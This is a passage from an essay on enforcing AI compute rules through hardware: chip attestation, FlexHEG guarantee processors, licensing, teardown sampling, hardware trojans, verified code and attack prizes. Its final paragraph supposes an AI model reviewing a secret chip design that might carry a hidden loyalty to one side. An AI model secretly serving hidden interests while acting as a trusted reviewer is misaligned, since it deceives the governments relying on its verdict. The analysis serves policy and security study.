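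An export-control agency has the opposite problem, because the cloud company it wants to check controls the guards and cameras. The Clipper chip's checksum and the security keys that Thomas Roche attacked were similarly weak against the person holding the device. A vendor can honestly say that its attestation meets its specification, and a laboratory can honestly certify it, even when the specification excludes attacks by the company operating the hardware, the only attacker that matters for enforcement.

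Designers could in principle fix this by strengthening the protection of memory, or by putting the key in a part of the machine that is harder to reach, and then enclosing the whole server in a case that detects being opened. They would then need a new assessment that treats the owner as the attacker and states how much time and money the attacker has. So far no public assessment of an AI chip has used those terms.

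### FlexHEG and the layered proposals

The most developed plan for building AI enforcement hardware properly is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a "guarantee processor" to an AI accelerator and putting both in a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor is a small auditable computer that monitors the accelerator's use and checks it against a set of rules. Its design would be open source, and the rules could change after installation. They might limit the computing power used in a training run, or require a model to pass certain tests before deployment.

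A companion report on the technical options compares versions ranging from modified firmware to new hardware. The report favors an "interlock", which places the guarantee processor on the path that data takes in and out of the accelerator. In that position, the processor can inspect and block the traffic itself instead of relying on what the accelerator reports. Such systems are still proposals, though the report estimated that they could be ready by 2027.

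Changeable rules are useful because nobody knows what limits will make sense in three years. But they raise the same question as the H20, since whoever signs the new rules controls the chip. A third report, on international uses, discusses agreements in which states accept signed updates. If the United States and China both had to sign each update, neither could use one to turn off the other's chips, which would be an improvement on a single company's signature. But either could block a repair to a security flaw, perhaps because it was exploiting the flaw.

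Rivals could also build separate devices, as Gustavus Simmons proposed for the seismic stations. Each government would attach its own monitor to the server and would only have to trust the one it built. This works well if the monitors only report. If each can also stop the machine, the owner has installed a kill switch for every participant. With two monitors that each block legitimate work by mistake with probability q, the chance of a wrongful stop is

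1 − (1 − q)² ≈ 2q

and a deliberate stop needs no mistake at all. Nuclear weapons engineers would recognize the "always/never" problem. A hospital or an air force that depends on AI will want the "always" half at least as much as the regulator wants the "never".

Some proposals do not require constant permission from outside. The RAND report *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) describes "offline licensing", in which a chip needs a renewable licence to keep working but does not have to stay connected to the issuer. It also describes a "fixed set", in which a chip can exchange data quickly only with a predetermined group of other chips, so that buyers cannot combine small purchases into one large cluster. The fixed set is less alarming to an owner, because nobody can use a limit fixed at the factory to restrict the chips further in a crisis.

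Foster wants something close to the licence. Reuters reported that his plan in 2025 was to track chips and keep unlicensed ones from starting up, and he now intends to introduce a bill that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. Foster, who has designed chips himself, told Reuters that Chinese work on artificial general intelligence with smuggled chips would be "as immediate as nuclear technology". A chip that will not run without a current licence resembles a weapon that will not arm without a code. But the United States put PALs on its own weapons and guarded them, and a PAL had to hold out only until somebody recovered the weapon. The lock on a GPU in Shenzhen would have to hold out for longer, because nobody is going to recover the chip.

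Two other groups assume that any single device will fail. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin School report, Harack and colleagues (2025) assume that the states in an agreement will use every opportunity to undermine one another, and ask what could still be verified. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), several of them at RAND, identify six approaches that they call largely independent. One relies on security features built into chips, two on separate devices attached to the chips, and three on people, including whistleblowers. They acknowledge that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attack.

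Independence does most of the work in that argument. Say each layer misses a violation 30 percent of the time. If the six fail independently, all of them miss it with probability

0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0007

or about one in 1,400. If the three technical layers all fail together, perhaps because they contain chips from the same factory, they count as one, and the probability is 0.3⁴, about one in 120. That is still good. The human layers may be what keeps it good, since an engineer who defects with a hard drive does not depend on anybody's attestation key. In a country that imprisons whistleblowers, though, those three layers could fail together as well.

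### Taking chips apart

An inspector who cannot trust a chip's statements can look at the chip. Dismantling destroys it, so he has to work from a sample. Suppose somebody has doctored a fraction f of a large fleet, and the inspector takes n chips at random and always recognizes a doctored one. The chance that he misses all of them is

P(miss) = (1 − f)^n

With f at 1 percent and n at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. At $30,000 a chip, the sample would cost $9 million, which is 0.3 percent of the $3 billion cost of a 100,000-chip fleet.

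To keep the chance of missing every doctored chip to 5 percent, inspectors would need to tear down about 3/f randomly chosen chips, where f is the fraction that are doctored. The sample size therefore depends on how many doctored chips would matter. Hiding a large training run would take thousands. If a cheat had to free 10,000 of 100,000 chips from their limits, f would be 10 percent, and 29 teardowns would be enough. If ten chips could do the damage, f would be 0.01 percent, and 300 teardowns would miss all ten 97 percent of the time. So sampling suits rules about very large computations but does little against someone who needs only a few machines.

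It also covers only the chips in the pool the inspector draws from. Faisal reports that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that people are smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China. Smuggled chips are not in the declared fleet, so inspectors cannot find them by tearing down chips from that fleet.

The formula's other assumption is that the inspector recognizes what he is looking at. Let d be the chance that he spots the alteration in a doctored chip. Then

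P(miss) = (1 − fd)^n

If d is 0.1 and the other figures stay the same, the chance of missing everything rises from 5 percent to 74 percent. If d is zero, the chance is 100 percent even if he dismantles the whole fleet. For James Gosler's colleagues at Sandia, d was close to zero.

Malicious changes can be hidden in hardware too. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) worked with designs on paper, changing the chemical treatment of some transistors but leaving the wiring and visible layers as they were. One such change would have weakened a random-number generator without making it fail its built-in tests. Other researchers showed the following year that suitable microscopy can reveal these changes, so d was above zero for a well-equipped laboratory, but close to zero for one that did not know to look for them.

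The best measurement of d comes from an exercise much like Sandia's hidden-code experiments. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) photographed four chips with an electron microscope, compared the images with design files into which colleagues had introduced 40 small discrepancies, and found 37 of them. That is far better than the evaluators did with Gosler's program, which gives some hope for teardown. But the most advanced chip was made with a 28-nanometer process, several generations behind current AI chips, and the team had the design files. Without those files, an inspector would have nothing to compare the images with.

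Random sampling is also of little use to a buyer who distrusts the original design. In 2025, China suspected that NVIDIA had put a kill switch in its chips. A manufacturer who did that would probably put it in every chip, so f would be 1. Tearing down many chips would then reveal no more than tearing down one, because the feature would be equally visible or hidden in all of them. Sampling can show how many chips differ from the others, but this buyer needs somebody to understand the design, which takes much longer than comparing photographs.

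Apple has tried a version of this for iPhone users. *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes the servers that run AI for them. Apple publishes the servers' software images so that outsiders can inspect them, and a user's phone is supposed to refuse to send data to a server whose software is not in the public log. Apple also takes high-resolution images of the components before it seals each server, and has an outside observer watch a later check. This is more than most companies offer, and it addresses tampering between factory and data center. But it still depends on trust in Apple's chip itself, which most iPhone owners already have and a foreign ministry would not.

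### Proofs and prizes

Both sides could avoid much of this work if the part that enforces the rule were small enough to prove correct. In 2009 Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification says, and a computer checked every step of the proof. seL4 is within the 10,000 lines that Robert Morris of the NSA had guessed he could trust completely. Gosler's hidden routine undermined that guess, but it seems much more plausible for code with a proof, because confidence no longer depends on a reader noticing something odd.

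The proof took about 20 person-years and assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly. The labor required was a good reason to expect that few systems would ever be verified this way, but it is a much weaker reason now that AI systems write long machine-checked proofs. A state also does not need to trust the author of such a proof, whether that is a rival government or a rival's AI model, because it can check the proof with software that its own programmers wrote.

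It does need to believe the theorem. "The guarantee processor never approves a training run above the limit" doesn't cover an accelerator that can communicate by a route the processor doesn't monitor, a probe on the memory, or whether the chip in the rack contains the circuit in the proof. The attacks of 2025 succeeded against physical properties that a proof about code would have assumed. So proofs could settle the software part of the dispute rather thoroughly, but the rest would depend on teardowns and enclosures.

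An attack prize is one way to test the rest in public. The sponsor gives sealed devices to anyone who wants one and pays whoever defeats one. The prize is worth little to outsiders unless they can verify the result, which is easy for attestation. The sponsor publishes a fresh random statement each month, and the winner returns it signed with a sealed device's key, which nobody is supposed to have. Anyone can check the signature, so the sponsor cannot quietly leave a successful attack out of the count, as a laboratory can. The winner can keep the method private until the repair is ready.

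An unclaimed prize is harder to interpret. It resembles Sandia's failed attacks and improves on them by letting anyone try, but nobody knows who did. A $1 million prize would attract academics and security companies, but not an intelligence service. The service might value a working method of running a forbidden training project at a hundred times as much, and its engineers would keep quiet. The prize can therefore support a claim such as "no university group could do this in two years". A treaty partner would want a stronger claim, but this one is already more definite than anything the public knows about a PAL.

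### Should the design be secret?

NVIDIA and a security agency could both give good reasons to refuse most of these measures. Secrecy slows attackers. Roche would surely have broken Infineon's chip faster with the source code. Chips are also expensive to recall, so if someone publishes a flaw in the enforcement circuit of a million GPUs, the owners can exploit it for as long as the machines last. The full design of a leading GPU is among the most valuable trade secrets in the world, and a plan that requires NVIDIA to give that design to Chinese inspectors would defeat the export controls it was supposed to enforce.

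Cryptographers usually reply that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key. This argument is especially strong here because the owner can buy as many chips as he likes and grind them down at leisure, so the design will not stay secret from a serious opponent. Secrecy mainly keeps out the people who would have reported a fault. For years, confidential evaluations missed the flaw that Roche found. Nobody can know whether publication would have exposed it sooner, but it is unlikely to have taken much longer.

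FlexHEG proposes a compromise in which the guarantee processor is open and the accelerator stays secret. I think this answers most of the objections about trade secrets if the open part is small and does nothing that competitors want to copy. OpenTitan, which Google and its partners announced in 2019, has shown that companies will share the design of a security chip. However, the compromise helps regulators more than buyers. A regulator mostly needs to trust the guarantee processor and its connections, while a buyer who fears a kill switch is worried about the accelerator, which remains closed.

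AI weakens the case for secrecy and also makes openness more dangerous in the short run. Models that can work out what an undocumented circuit or program does will shorten the delay that secrecy provides, and they will find faults even faster if the design is published. Which effect matters more depends on whether the designer can search for faults first. Faults are best found before anyone depends on a design, as happened when Anthropic's researchers found the weakness in HAWK.

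With chips the order is harder to keep. A designer can search with the models of the year in which he sends the chip to the factory, and the owner can search with whatever exists until the chip wears out. Suppose there is an even chance of a serious flaw in the first design, the designer's AI finds and fixes it 80 percent of the time, and a later model finds 95 percent of what the first one missed. Then the chance that an owner eventually defeats the chip is

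0.5 × 0.2 × 0.95 ≈ 0.095

or nearly one in ten, although the designer did a good job by the standards of his year. Firmware can be patched, if the owner of the chip lets it be. The circuits can't. An assessment of enforcement hardware probably needs an expiry date, and five years would be optimistic.

More speculatively, two governments could give a secret chip design to an AI model, let it search for kill switches or ways around the limit, take from it only a short answer in an agreed form, and then erase everything. The model would do the job of a cleared outside reviewer, but without a career to protect or a memory of the design that could leak, and the machine it ran on would serve as an information barrier. The model could also check far more of the design for itself than Clipper's reviewers could. But the governments would first have to agree that the model had no hidden loyalty, which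 nobody knows how to establish, and then find a computer to run it on that both of them trusted. The computer Kütt and Glaser used for this reason was an Apple IIe, which is far too weak to run such a model.
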